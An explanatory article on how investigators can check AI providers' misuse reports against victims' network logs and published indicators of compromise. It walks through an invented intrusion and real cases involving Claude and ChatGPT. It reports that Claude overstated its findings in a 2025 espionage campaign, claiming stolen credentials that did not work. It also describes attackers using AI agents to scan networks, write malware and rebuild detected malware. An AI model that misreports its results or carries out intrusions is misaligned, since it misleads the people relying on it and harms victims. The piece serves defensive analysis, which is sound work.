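# Account telemetry and network indicators in reports of AI-assisted intrusions

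## Two records of one intrusion

A network intrusion is an outsider's unauthorised entry into an organisation's computers, usually to steal data, spy or extort money. Some intruders now use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They ask a model to find weak points in a network, write malicious programs or sort stolen files. The more ambitious ones connect the model to software that carries out its suggestions automatically. The companies that sell access to these models look for such customers and ban those they find. Some then publish a misuse report, which describes what the banned customers did.

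Investigators on the victim's side have an older kind of publication. When an attacked organisation calls in a security company, or a government agency takes up the case, the investigators work from traces on the victim's machines, and what they publish is an incident-response report. (The term also covers the reports in which security companies describe a whole campaign against many victims.)

Comparing an AI provider's report with the victim's helps a reader check the provider's claim less often than one might expect, because the provider and the victim see different parts of the same chain of events.

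### What each side records

Account telemetry is what an AI provider records about a customer's use: registration details, the addresses from which the customer connects, prompts, the model's replies, tool calls (requests by the model for a program to run an operation) and the time of each. It can reveal a lot about an intrusion. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a collection of cases from December 2025 to August 2026, gives the handle of a Russian-speaking operator ("JackPoterz"), names the malicious programs in the operator's toolkit and counts more than 20 organisations among the targets. It also describes how AI agents rebuilt those programs whenever a security product detected them. Much of this presumably came from reading the sessions, which firewalls do not record.

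Victim-side telemetry is what the attacked organisation and its security suppliers record. *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), published by the US standards agency NIST, lists what it usually contains. Network equipment logs the time of a connection, the addresses at both ends, the port (a number that identifies the service the traffic is for) and whether the equipment let the connection through. Computers record running programs, user accounts and files, and sometimes a history of typed commands. Mail systems keep senders, subject lines and attachments. None of these records shows who or what composed a command.

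Investigators extract indicators of compromise ("indicators") from such records. An indicator is an item whose presence in a log suggests a particular intrusion, such as a file hash, a domain name or an IP address (the number that identifies a machine's connection to the internet). A useful list can be short. Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues (2023), in *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence*, give the example of APT33, a hacking group that the security industry considers state-sponsored. British officials and industry partners circulated nine file hashes and email subject lines, five IP addresses and seven domain names so that organisations could search their networks for them.

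A file hash is a short value that a standard formula produces from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, and practically any change to a file produces a different one. A hash is therefore a very precise indicator, but an attacker can make it useless by recompiling the program or making some other trivial change. A command-and-control server is a machine that an attacker uses to send instructions to compromised computers and receive data from them. Its address tends to remain useful as an indicator somewhat longer, because replacing the server can mean finding a new hosting company and altering the malicious program.

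Techniques (short for tactics, techniques and procedures, or TTPs) are an attacker's methods, such as guessing passwords on a remote login page and then copying the mailboxes, as opposed to the particular files and addresses. Investigators can derive techniques from either record. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) summarised the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned and mapped it onto MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. Many attackers share the same techniques, which makes it hard to link the two records. Almost 65% of the actors in that study used the model to disguise files or code, so a banned account used for this and a victim who found disguised files may be unrelated.

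The last item is the egress address, the IP address from which an attacker's traffic appears to come, which may be far from the attacker. In *Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and agencies from nine other countries describe how hackers linked to China send their traffic through several hijacked devices, mostly home and small-office routers. The traffic usually leaves through a device in the target's region. Several groups may share one network, and some networks also have legitimate customers. The address in the victim's log then belongs to a stranger's router. The attacker can also reach the AI provider by a different route, so the two records may hold different egress addresses for the same person.

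### Where the commands run

In most cases, the AI provider's computers never connect to the victim's. A language model produces text, and Anthropic's *How tool use works*, written for programmers who build on Claude, says the model "never runs anything on its own". When a customer connects the model to tools, the work proceeds in a loop.

1. The customer's program sends the model a prompt and a description of the available tools, for example one that runs commands.
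2. The model replies with a tool call, which names the tool and gives the text of the command.
3. The customer's program runs the command, normally on a machine that the customer controls.
4. The program sends the output back to the model in a new request, and the model replies with another tool call or a final answer.

In an intrusion, the machine in step 3 is the attacking machine. It contacts the victim, and the victim's firewall logs whatever egress address that machine uses, not the provider's address. The provider logs the requests and replies in steps 1, 2 and 4. It learns about step 3 only from what the attacker's program returns, which may be incomplete or altered.

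The spies in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) seem to have worked this way. Their commands ran on dedicated penetration-testing systems, machines with tools for probing a network's defences. Guru and colleagues later specified that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, ran on a machine with Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with such tools.

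A few tools, including web search, web-page fetching and code execution, are exceptions because Anthropic runs them on its own servers. According to Anthropic's *Data policies*, sessions in the web version of Claude Code also run in virtual machines that the company manages, and their outgoing traffic passes through a proxy that keeps an audit log. If an attacker used one of these services, some of the traffic that reached the victim could come from the provider's systems, and the provider would have its own record of it.

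Another exception is SesameOp, a backdoor (a program that gives an attacker continuing access to a machine) that Microsoft researchers found in July 2025. The infected machine collected the attacker's commands through one of OpenAI's programming interfaces. The victim's network log should therefore show connections to OpenAI, and OpenAI's log should show the same connections from the victim's network. However, Decipher's *Google* (2025) reported that the investigation found the account behind the backdoor had made only limited calls to the interface and had not otherwise used OpenAI's models or services, so a model apparently did none of the hacking.

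### An invented intrusion

Suppose an attacker wants the customer files of a freight company, which has a file-transfer portal on the internet at 203.0.113.20. (This address and the others below come from blocks reserved for examples.) The attacker reaches the AI provider through a commercial relay service at 192.0.2.10 and the victim through a hijacked home router at 198.51.100.77. The command-and-control server is at 198.51.100.200. An agent program on the attacker's laptop runs the model's tool calls.

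| Step | What the provider logs | What the victim logs | Items in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scan, 02:10 | Connection from 192.0.2.10; a prompt about an "authorised test" of 203.0.113.20; a tool call to run a port scanner; the list of open ports that came back | Firewall: 1,000 connection attempts in 40 seconds from 198.51.100.77 to 203.0.113.20 | Time, target address, port numbers |
| 2. Entry, 02:50 | A tool call with the text of a web request that exploits a flaw in the portal; the portal's response | Web server: the request, from 198.51.100.77; then an unfamiliar process on the portal machine | Time, target address, path of the request |
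| 3. Script, 03:15 | The full text of a 60-line script that collects passwords, with a blank for the server address | A file named inv.py, its hash and the process that ran it; a first connection to 198.51.100.200 | Approximate time; most of the script, if the victim still has the file |
| 4. Theft of credentials, 03:40 | The script's output, with 14 user names and passwords; a tool call to try them; the model's summary, which counts 11 as valid | Sign-in log: 14 attempts on the file server from the portal machine, 3 of them successful | Time, user names |
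| 5. Removal of data, 05:00 | Nothing that night; the next day, a prompt with 30 file names and a request to rank them by value | 40 gigabytes from the file server to 198.51.100.200 in two hours | Perhaps some file names |

Each entry in the last column is a potential match, meaning the same item, or one derived from it, in two records of an intrusion. Strangers constantly scan every internet-facing machine, so the portal's address alone is weak evidence. An attempt on the same flaw, at the same address, in the same minute is much stronger evidence. The relay's address and the router's address are never paired in the last column, although they seem the obvious ones to compare.

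The script is probably the best candidate for matching the two records, but comparing hashes won't work. The model left a blank that the attacker filled in, so the provider's copy and the file on the victim's disk have different hashes even though 59 of the 60 lines are identical. Someone would have to compare the text itself, which is possible only if the victim kept the file and both sides are willing to show their copies to the same person.

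The records in the fourth row disagree, as they could in a real intrusion. Anthropic found that Claude frequently overstated its findings in the 2025 campaign, and that some of the credentials it reported did not work. In the invented case, anyone who had only the account telemetry would think eleven passwords had been stolen, but the victim's sign-in log shows the number was three. The provider has almost no trace of the data's removal, the worst event of the night for the freight company, because the attacker used an ordinary copying tool and didn't need a model.

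A third record may exist on the attacker's laptop. According to Anthropic, Claude Code can store sessions on the user's machine for up to 30 days by default. Police who seized the laptop in time might find prompts, commands and output together, but investigators can hardly count on that.

If anything, the example overstates how much the two records overlap, because the model takes part in most of the steps. In the sample that Guru and colleagues studied, 574 of the 832 actors (69%) used the model to develop tools, mostly malware, and only 54 used it for lateral movement (getting from one machine to another inside a network). They also discuss an actor who builds working malware with a model and leaves no evidence of deploying it. Such an account has no matching record in any victim's logs, or at least none yet.

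### The four parts of a provider's claim

Misuse reports tend to present as one finding what is really several. In November 2025 Anthropic wrote that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002, had targeted roughly 30 organisations and broken into a handful of them, and that AI had carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work independently. (The dispute that made the gap between the two records well known began here, since, as Murray noted in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (2025), the company published no indicators.) A claim of this type has four parts:

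1. An intrusion happened.
2. This actor did it.
3. The actor used the model.
4. The model did a stated share of the work unaided.

Good evidence for one part does not carry over to the next. A sceptical reader wants corroboration for each part, meaning support from a record that the claimant did not produce or supply the contents for. For an AI provider's claim, that usually means victim-side telemetry, which bears mainly on the first two parts.

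The victim's logs are better evidence of whether an intrusion happened. In the invented case, the three successful sign-ins and the 40 gigabytes of outgoing traffic would establish it without the provider's records. Account telemetry can strongly suggest an intrusion if it includes command output that looks as if it came from inside a company's network. But that output passed through the attacker's machine, and the attacker might have been practising on a test network.

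Attribution to an actor usually starts with evidence from the victim's side. Paine and colleagues describe two methods. In the simpler one, analysts group different malicious files that come from one source and connect to the same command-and-control server. In the more laborious one, they cluster combinations of techniques across several campaigns and weigh these against the choice of targets and the political background. The AI provider can also contribute a good deal, because people reveal their language, handles and plans in prompts. Its account records can be misleading, though. In one of the cases that Anthropic published in 2026, criminals stole a target's AI API keys (codes that identify a program to the provider) and used one of them for about three weeks in attacks on other organisations. The registration details for that key would have pointed to a victim.

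Account telemetry is almost the only evidence for the third part, use of the model. The freight company's investigators could read all of inv.py and suspect that a model wrote it, but they could not tell which model, or whether the attacker had got the script from somebody else. An incident-response report with no mention of AI therefore hardly counts against a provider's claim, because one would expect the same omission whether or not the attacker had used a model.

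The stated share of the work is also an estimate based on account telemetry. Anthropic derived its 80 to 90 percent from the tempo of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. Calculating a share requires a total, but the company acknowledged in the same report that it could see only the use of Claude. Suppose that the agent program in the invented case ran 200 tool calls and the attacker typed eight messages. Counted by actions, the model did 96 percent of the work. But the attacker also copied the data by hand, and choosing the target and arranging the router took days, so the figure could be almost anything depending on what one counts. An investigator can use the victim's logs to check one basis for such an estimate, the speed. Several actions per second rule out a person typing each one, but an ordinary port scanner is just as fast and uses no model.

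## Matching an incident-response report against network logs

When an incident-response report includes indicators, any organisation can test part of it without the publisher's help. If the report gives the address of a command-and-control server, a company can search its own firewall log for connections to that address. A genuine match alerts the company to a possible intrusion and also corroborates the report, because the investigators did not produce the log. Security professionals were making this check long before AI providers began to publish misuse reports, so it is the natural standard for those reports.

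Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Exposing the Undercurrent* (2026) is a good recent example. It describes UNC2814, a hacking group with suspected links to China that had broken into 53 organisations in 42 countries, mainly telecoms companies and government bodies. The group used a backdoor that Google calls GRIDTIDE, which read its commands from cells in a Google Sheets spreadsheet. Google published file names, hashes, IP addresses, domain names and ready-made search queries. Less than three weeks later, Daniel (2026), in *Tracking GRIDTIDE*, checked the 26 IP addresses and more than 150 domains against telemetry from VisionHeight, an outside security company.

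### From a list to a confirmed hit

A defender who receives such a list has five things to do.

1. Collect the indicators, along with whatever the publisher wrote about each.
2. Note when the investigators first saw each one in use and, if they say, when they last did.
3. Search stored logs for the period in question.
4. Look at what surrounds each hit: the machine, the program, the time, the traffic before and after.
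5. Confirm the hit with a second trace, or reject it for a stated reason.

Collecting the indicators is mostly clerical work. Publishers put brackets around the dots in an address, as in 130[.]94[.]6[.]228, so that nobody connects to it by accidentally clicking, and the defender has to remove them. The descriptions of the addresses need more attention. Google's list describes one address as the server that held the group's tools and another as merely the target of a command that checked a connection. A match with the tool server is much more alarming. Paine and colleagues think an indicator without context is not much use, although investigators sometimes remove the context to protect a client.

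Reports often leave out the dates when network indicators were in use. *Russian GRU Targeting Western Logistics Entities and Technology Companies* (2025), an alert from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) that US agencies issued with foreign partners, is better than most. It has separate columns for June, July and August 2024 listing the addresses from which a hacking unit of Russian military intelligence guessed passwords, so a defender knows which part of the log to read. Google's table has no dates for individual items. The company says only that the group had used this infrastructure since at least 2023.

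The search is limited to the records the organisation kept, and useful ones include DNS queries (the look-ups that turn a domain name into an IP address) and the hashes of email attachments. A company that deletes its DNS log after 90 days could not have used Google's list, published in February 2026, to find a 2023 intrusion. Attackers also delete records. In its account of a data thief it tracks as Storm-2949, Microsoft describes a script that cleared Windows event logs and command history on the victim's machines.

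One search of the logs is rarely enough because new indicators keep appearing. *Investigating the Temporal Dynamics of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2024) tracked when indicators were published for six software vulnerabilities. In several cases, publication started slowly, jumped, and then slowed again, like the curve of an epidemic. A defender who searched only during the slow start would have missed most of the indicators.

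The last two steps take judgement. Suppose the investigators of the invented freight-company intrusion publish their indicators, and a furniture wholesaler searches its own logs for them. It finds 198.51.100.77, the hijacked home router through which the attacker reached the freight company. The wholesaler's sign-in log shows that address every weekday at about nine, for a bookkeeper who has worked from home for years. The router is the bookkeeper's, so the wholesaler need not treat the match as a sign of intrusion, but it should tell the bookkeeper that the router was hijacked and should probably check any sign-ins at odd hours.

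The wholesaler also finds 198.51.100.200, the command-and-control server, in its logs. One of its file servers connected to that address at 3:10 on a Sunday morning and then sent out six gigabytes. Nobody at the company can explain the traffic, and the file server's disk holds a script nearly identical to inv.py, which together are very strong evidence that the match is real.

### What each kind of indicator is worth

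The usual ranking of indicators comes from *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013), a blog post by the security researcher David Bianco. The security company Mandiant had just published a report on a Chinese hacking group, and Bianco saw defenders discussing its list of domain names but largely ignoring an appendix on the traces left by more than 40 of the group's tools. The pyramid ranks indicators by how much trouble it causes an attacker when defenders detect and block them. From bottom to top, the levels are file hashes, IP addresses, domain names, traces on networks and machines, tools, and techniques.

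Indicators mostly become less precise toward the top of the pyramid, so a higher position does not mean stronger evidence. Innocent software can easily behave like malicious software but practically never has the same hash. Paine and colleagues draw the pyramid with "more precise" at the bottom, and add that the exact trade-off between precision and durability still needs research.

**File hashes.** The significance of a hash match depends on what the file is. Many unrelated attackers use the same open-source malware, and a hash of that malware would match all of them. Some of the hashes in Google's list are for components of SoftEther, a free VPN program with many legitimate users. *A SoK for SoCs* (Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2026) reports that tools that extract indicators automatically may list the hash of PowerShell, a standard part of Windows. A search for that hash would produce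 hits on ordinary office computers.

According to *Operationalizing Cyber Threat Intelligence with GraphRAG* (2026), an attacker needs less than an hour to recompile a program, which changes its hash. But some hashes last longer than others. Paine and colleagues expect a malicious document to change sooner than a scouting tool that never contacts the attacker's servers, because the document usually contains a theme and a link tailored to one campaign.

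Defenders can get around this weakness with fuzzy hashes, which stay similar when files are similar. They can also use a detection rule published by Google that flags any Linux program containing at least six of seven byte sequences found in GRIDTIDE. Bianco would place both near the top of the pyramid, with tools, because an attacker has to rewrite much of the program to evade them.

An attacker can get a new IP address by renting another server, which the GraphRAG paper estimates takes a day or two. An attacker who uses Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, may change address constantly without noticing.

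An IP address is a precise indicator only while one attacker has sole use of it, which is often not the case. Cloud companies reassign addresses from customer to customer, and mobile networks and VPN services put many users behind one address. Content delivery networks, which stand between websites and their visitors, are an extreme case of sharing. In *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains*, Mashood and Nabeel (2026) examined 1.52 million domains that at least five security scanners had flagged between January and May 2026. Two IP addresses each served more than 230,000 of these domains, which they attribute to attackers' use of Cloudflare, a content delivery network. Cloudflare also serves a large part of the legitimate web, so a defender can learn almost nothing from a log entry with either address.

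**Domain names.** An attacker must register, pay for and host a domain, and in 2013 Bianco thought this made domains slightly harder to replace than IP addresses. That difference may since have disappeared. Mashood and Nabeel found 2,168 malicious domains registered with the same company on the same day, and more than three quarters of the attackers' domains belonged to batches of five or more. The MITRE ATT&CK technique entry *Acquire Infrastructure* (2020) also mentions domains that attackers use only once.

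Many attackers use a dynamic DNS service instead of registering a domain. Such a service lets customers create a name under a domain that the service owns and point that name at any address, often for free. UNC2814 had dozens of these names. A full name such as appler[.]kozow[.]com is a precise indicator, but kozow[.]com alone would also match every other customer of the service.

Control of a domain can also change over time. Mashood and Nabeel classed 10.7% of their sample as legitimate sites that attackers had probably taken over, mostly by the crude test of whether the domain was at least three years old. Visits made before the takeover are harmless. MITRE ATT&CK records a campaign in which hackers re-registered expired command-and-control domains once used by Andromeda, an older malicious program. A log entry for one of those domains could indicate either attacker, and an analyst can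 only tell which from the date.

**File paths and service names.** GRIDTIDE ran from /usr/sbin/xapt and started itself through the service xapt.service. Bianco ranks such traces above domains because the attacker has to reconfigure the tool to change them. That rank seems too high for a file name, which takes seconds to change. A behavior built into the program, such as the way it formats its messages, deserves the higher rank.

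Attackers choose these names to look familiar. Google thinks the name xapt imitates an old tool from Debian, a family of Linux systems, so a match on a Debian machine might be the real tool. Google's investigators first found the imitation on CentOS, which belongs to a different Linux family, where a Debian tool would serve no purpose. Storm-2949 installed ScreenConnect, a commercial remote-support program, and tried to disguise the service as a Windows component. At a company whose own technicians use ScreenConnect, a search for the program would mostly return their legitimate use of it.

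Network traces have the same problem. GRIDTIDE's requests to Google's servers carried the standard label of a Google software library for Java. Other programs built on the library can send the same label.

**Techniques.** An attacker may need months to redesign how an operation works, according to the GraphRAG paper. But administrators also routinely use the most common techniques. The alert on Russian military intelligence lists whoami, which prints the current user's name, and hostname, which prints the machine's name, among the programs whose unusual use may indicate an intrusion. The agencies warn that searching for these tools without further conditions may produce an overwhelming number of false positives.

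Adding conditions to a search helps a great deal. One of Google's queries looks for connections to Google Sheets, which are common in most offices, so it also requires that the program is not a web browser and that it uses one of a few operations on which GRIDTIDE relies. In the Storm-2949 case, the attacker worked mostly through the victim's own cloud administration features, and Microsoft listed only three IP addresses as indicators. The sequence of events was much stronger evidence than the addresses. The attacker changed a database server's firewall rules, connected to the database, took data and deleted the changed rules. An administrator might have good reason to do any one of these things, but is unlikely to have good reason to do all four in a row.

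*Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) describes a method for building detections that are meant to be hard to evade and to avoid overwhelming defenders with false alarms.

### How long indicators last

The evidence doesn't support the GraphRAG paper's conclusion, drawn from the pyramid, that a detection plan dominated by hashes, addresses and domains has a useful life "measured in hours". That figure assumes that attackers replace these indicators as fast as they can, but often they don't. Configuration data from UNC2814's VPN suggests that the group had been using that infrastructure since July 2018, more than seven years before Google exposed it. Paine and colleagues report from their own experience that server addresses and domains are effective against users of Cobalt Strike, a commercial attack tool, if defenders refresh the list regularly.

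Other indicators are old before anyone publishes them. The Russian unit's password-guessing addresses were nine to eleven months old when the alert came out, and the agencies advised readers to vet them before blocking any. Among the attackers' own domains in Mashood and Nabeel's study, the median age at first detection was 60 days. About 30% were a week old or less, and 10% were older than 403 days. These figures measure how long a domain had existed before a scanner flagged it, not how long the attacker kept using it afterwards. They also leave out most domains that attackers had held for three years, because the study counted any domain of that age as a hijacked legitimate site.

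A single probe often can't show whether a server is still in use. *BotScan* (2026) probed groups of addresses that contained command-and-control servers for botnets, which are networks of hijacked devices such as cameras. The researchers probed every second day for 20 days, and the median server answered one probe in ten. They suspect that the servers were set up to avoid detection or were busy. A defender who deletes an indicator after one unanswered connection will therefore often be wrong. The probes also found 514 servers that an earlier scan had missed, and new ones were still appearing on the last day, so any published list of such servers is likely to be incomplete.

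If each level of the pyramid were harder to replace than the one below, we would expect it to have fewer distinct items. Counts from AlienVault, a public exchange for indicators, fit this pattern reasonably well at the top and poorly in the middle. Paine and colleagues report that, as of January 2023, it listed about 5.5 million hashes of the most common type, 5.4 million IPv4 addresses, 64.8 million domain names, some 27,000 malware families and 631 groups. Paine and colleagues suggest that the number of domain names is so high partly because some malware may generate them automatically.

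Old addresses are more useful for investigating a past intrusion than for blocking the next one. An address that an attacker abandoned in 2024 is useless in a firewall today, but it can still identify a connection in a log from 2024. The address needs a date, because a connection to it in 2026 may have reached a different tenant.

### Working out the odds

How far a hit should change a defender's mind depends on how often the same hit occurs in networks that the attacker never touched. Odds make this easy to calculate:

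odds after the hit = odds before × (share of victims with the hit ÷ share of other networks with the hit)

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an attacker broke into 1 in 1,000 networks of a certain type, so the odds for any one of them are 1 to 999. A defender of one such network finds a technique that occurs in 90% of victims and 30% of other networks. Because the technique is three times as common among victims, the odds become 3 to 999, which raises the chance that this network is a victim only from 0.1% to about 0.3%.

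Now suppose the defender finds a connection to a dedicated server that only this attacker uses. Such a connection appears in the logs of 60% of true victims. It also appears in the logs of 0.01% of other networks, perhaps because a security researcher or an automatic scanner once visited the server. The ratio is 6,000, so the odds that the network is a true victim become 6,000 to 999, a chance of about 86%.

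Counting networks gives the same answer. Out of a million networks, 1,000 would be victims. The technique would appear in 900 victims and 299,700 other networks, while the server would appear in 600 victims and about 100 other networks.

| Indicator | Among victims | Among others | Chance after a hit | Chance after no hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common technique | 90% | 30% | 0.3% | 0.014% |
| Dedicated server | 60% | 0.01% | 86% | 0.04% |
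| Same server, after the address went to a new customer with ordinary visitors | 60% | 1% | 5.7% | 0.04% |
| Dedicated server, one of many that the attacker rotates | 6% | 0.01% | 38% | 0.09% |

After an address is reassigned, it looks the same in the log, but the chance that a hit is genuine falls from 86% to 6%. The date of the connection therefore matters a great deal.

In the last column, failing to find the common technique lowers the chance of an intrusion more than failing to find the dedicated server does, because nearly every victim would show the technique and many would never have contacted that server. The common technique is therefore fairly good for ruling out an intrusion, provided that the logs are complete, but bad for establishing that one happened. When the attacker rotates servers, finding no trace of one of them leaves the chance almost unchanged, at 0.1%.

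Defenders can combine hits by multiplying the ratios. A network with both the technique and the dedicated server has odds of 18,000 to 999 of being a victim, or a 95% chance. Multiplying works only if the hits are independent of each other, both among victims and among other networks. A file's hash and its path are nearly one piece of evidence. If an employee installs SoftEther for private reasons, the log may show a file, a service and an encrypted connection, all with one harmless cause.

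UNC2814 targeted telecoms companies, so a telecoms company might reasonably use a starting chance of 1 in 50. A hit on the common technique would raise that to 6%, and a hit on the dedicated server would raise it to 99%. Real percentages are hard to find, and Google's list has none. A defender can at least estimate how common a hit is in innocent networks by running the same search on logs from before the campaign began.

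### When the published list is wrong

Matching a report against network logs works only if the investigators printed the right indicators. On 26 February 2026, the day after Google's report appeared, Erik Hjelmvik of Netresec, which makes software for analysing network traffic, compared the report with the May 2025 alert on Russian military intelligence. In *CISA mixup of IOC domains* (Hjelmvik, 2026), he reported two odd entries in the alert.

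One was accesscan[.]org, which apparently nobody has ever registered. Google's list has names under accesscam[.]org, with an m, which belongs to the dynamic DNS company Dynu. The other was glize[.]com, which seems to have been the website of a marketing firm in Malta. Hjelmvik suspects that the agencies meant giize[.]com or gleeze[.]com, both of which also belong to Dynu and appear in Google's list.

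A defender who blocked the misspelled glize[.]com, as the agencies suggested, would have cut off an innocent company. A rule for accesscan[.]org would have done nothing, whereas a rule for the correct spelling would have caught at least eleven of the names that Google later attributed to UNC2814. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, has the same two misspellings in its web version of the alert.

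Hjelmvik also found the overlap between the two lists surprisingly large, given that one concerned Russian hackers and the other Chinese ones. At least eleven of the parent domains in Google's list appear in the alert. A reader might conclude that the two groups share servers, or that one of the attributions is wrong. CISA cautions that security companies' groupings of hackers may not correspond exactly to the government's.

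The overlap has a more ordinary explanation, which is that both groups used the same cheap supplier, along with many other people. The agencies listed these domains under the alert's protective measures, not its indicators, as part of a set of 37 hosting and testing services that the Russian unit often uses and that many organisations could do without. Each entry begins with an asterisk, which stands for any name under that domain, whereas Google listed specific names that UNC2814 had created. Both documents also give IP addresses, which are more specific, but they have none in common.

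Google's list gives the same hash for two SoftEther components with different names and descriptions. Either they are copies of one file or someone pasted a hash into the wrong row, and a defender who searches for it can't tell which component a hit refers to. Details also get lost when others republish a list. KPMG's *UNC2814* (2026), a summary for the accounting firm's clients, appears to list the bare domain kozow[.]com where Google had named specific customers' subdomains. Anyone who searched for the bare domain would also get hits for other customers' subdomains.

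Mistakes like these are to be expected, given how people make the lists. Paine and colleagues describe transcription errors as a common problem during busy incidents. Vasan and colleagues surveyed 18 practitioners at five organisations. Thirteen had trouble picking relevant events out of noisy logs, and only three used language models to do it. Vasan and colleagues then tested three recent models on evidence from malware they had run themselves. The models separated malicious items from harmless ones better than fixed rules did, but they recovered only a fraction of the indicators, and an expert still had to check the result.

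Hjelmvik needed no access to anyone's network to find the misspelled domains. Both lists were public, and so were the registration records.

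## Finding checkable evidence in an AI provider's report

An outsider can check a misuse report the way Hjelmvik checked the government alert only if the provider publishes something to look up. Many case studies describe over several pages who the customers seemed to be, what they asked for and what the provider did about it, but include no network addresses or domains. Readers can usefully ask of each factual statement who, apart from the provider, could find out that it was wrong.

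The items in an AI provider's report differ in who can check them. Anyone can check searchable items, such as a domain, a file hash or an online handle that the provider has printed. Third-party items can be checked only by another company, such as the victim, an email service or the firm that rented the attacker a server. Prompts, refusals and account counts are mostly provider-only items, because only the provider and the customer have the records.

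### Sorting the statements in one case

Anthropic's September 2026 report has a case study on suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment not to publish it. One French-speaking affiliate went by frkoo. The statements below come from that case study.

| Statement | Who could check it | Type |
|---|---|---|
| frkoo registered policenationale[.]cc, which imitates the French police | Anyone, in domain records | Searchable |
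| A shop for stolen card data reached its customers through the Telegram bot @Soraki_Bot | Anyone, while the bot is online; Telegram afterwards | Searchable, then third-party |
| Ten rented Amazon servers downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys | Amazon | Third-party |
| Attackers reached an airline's systems, which held tens of millions of passenger records | The airline, which Anthropic does not name | Third-party |
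| AI agents did nearly all the work in a theft of sign-in tokens that took about 34 hours | Anthropic | Provider-only |

The domain and the Telegram bot are the easiest items to check, but they provide the least evidence about AI, since criminals registered look-alike domains long before chatbots existed. Finding policenationale[.]cc in the registration records would give some support to Anthropic's account of the criminal, but not to its account of Claude. The statement about the AI agents, which most readers care about most, depends on account telemetry alone.

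The airline could confirm or refute much of the passage if it came forward. Anthropic says it contacted victims, so the airline may well know that the passage is about its systems. Until then, outsiders can only guess which airline it is by looking for those that disclosed a breach at about the right time.

An item's type depends partly on what the provider decides to print. If a provider publishes the email address behind a banned account, any company can search its mail logs for it. If the provider withholds the address, the same fact is a third-party item at best. (The reasons for withholding such things are a separate matter.)

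### What the companies print

The table compares three publications by AI providers with Google's report on UNC2814, the telecoms hackers who used the GRIDTIDE backdoor. Google's is an incident-response report, so it shows what the others leave out.

| Publication | Prompts | Account counts | Techniques | Malware names | Addresses and domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025, three hacking cases | Paraphrases | None; "a cluster" or "a small number" | Broad categories of model use | Mostly other companies' names: XenoRAT, GOVERSHELL, HealthKick | None |
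| Anthropic, June 2026 study | Converted into technique codes | 832 | ATT&CK entries, with percentages | General types only | None |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Mostly paraphrases, some short quotations | In some cases; no overall total | Described in prose | Many, including PowerChrome and SECOMS64 | In several cases |
| Google, February 2026, UNC2814 | Not a report on model use | Not a report on model use | Yes, with search queries | GRIDTIDE | 26 IP addresses, more than 150 domains |

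Paraphrased prompts are hard to use as evidence, even for an investigator who has the victim's files. OpenAI says one customer asked for code that reads saved browser passwords, but thousands of programs do that. With ten lines of the actual code, the investigator could search a recovered file for the same lines.

Readers can search for the malware names in a provider's report. A search for XenoRAT leads to other companies' reports, with hashes, but if only the provider uses a name, the search may lead back to the provider.

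### One email address in two records

The best match in these reports concerns a single email address. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a cluster of ChatGPT accounts whose users wrote in Chinese. OpenAI linked the accounts to hackers whom the security companies Proofpoint and Volexity call UNK_DROPPITCH and UTA0388, respectively.

Proofpoint's *Phish and Chips* describes the attacks from the victims' side. In April and May 2025, the hackers posed as an investment firm and emailed investment analysts who followed Taiwan's semiconductor industry, proposing to work with them. One email linked to an archive that contained a harmless program and a malicious library for that program to load. The library contained HealthKick, a simple backdoor. Proofpoint published file hashes, server addresses, domains and two email addresses that the group used to deliver malware.

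According to OpenAI, the account users asked for short, formal emails from invented academics and conference organisers, in Chinese, English and Japanese. They also asked for help with a program that would take an attacker's commands over an encrypted connection. OpenAI adds that the email address used to register at least one ChatGPT account was "reportedly" also used to send phishing messages (emails that trick people into opening malware or giving up passwords).

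An email address belongs to one mailbox, so OpenAI could compare a phishing address with every account it has and would hardly ever get a match by accident. The word "reportedly" implies that OpenAI knew about the registration from its own records and about the phishing from somebody else's, so this is a real match between account telemetry and victim-side telemetry.

The ChatGPT account probably belonged to the hackers, not to an innocent person whose mailbox they had hijacked. Proofpoint says that UNK_DROPPITCH owned the addresses it used, and an innocent owner would be unlikely to ask ChatGPT for phishing emails and remote-control software. Proofpoint does describe another group, UNK_FistBump, that sent phishing emails from Taiwanese university accounts it had probably compromised.

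OpenAI did not print the address, which is a more serious problem for the reader. It could be one of Proofpoint's two addresses or one that Volexity had found. OpenAI says in the web version of the case study, *Cyber Operation* (2025), that it shared relevant indicators with industry partners. If the address was among them, a partner could confirm the match, but everyone else has to rely on OpenAI's claim.

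If OpenAI is right about the overlap, someone with access to a phishing mailbox also had a ChatGPT account. That and the content of the accounts are good evidence that this group used the model, but they don't show that ChatGPT wrote any email that reached an analyst. Proofpoint has at least one of the emails and reproduces it in translation, so OpenAI could search its logs for the original wording with Proofpoint's help. OpenAI doesn't report such a search.

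The malware overlap is weaker evidence. OpenAI says "implementation details" in the users' code resembled GOVERSHELL (Volexity's name for the group's malware) or HealthKick. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Aligned UTA0388 Uses AI Tools in Global Phishing Campaigns*, Volexity found five variants of GOVERSHELL, which progressed from basic command-line access to encrypted web connections. The ChatGPT users asked for help with a similar change, but many ordinary programs have also moved from unencrypted to encrypted connections, and OpenAI published no code that an outsider could compare with the malware.

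In a later campaign, Proofpoint saw typing mistakes in the commands that the operators sent to infected machines, and concluded that people were probably entering them by hand. OpenAI thought that the group mainly wanted to speed up its existing work. Together, these findings are limited evidence that the model played a modest role, at least in that part of the operation.

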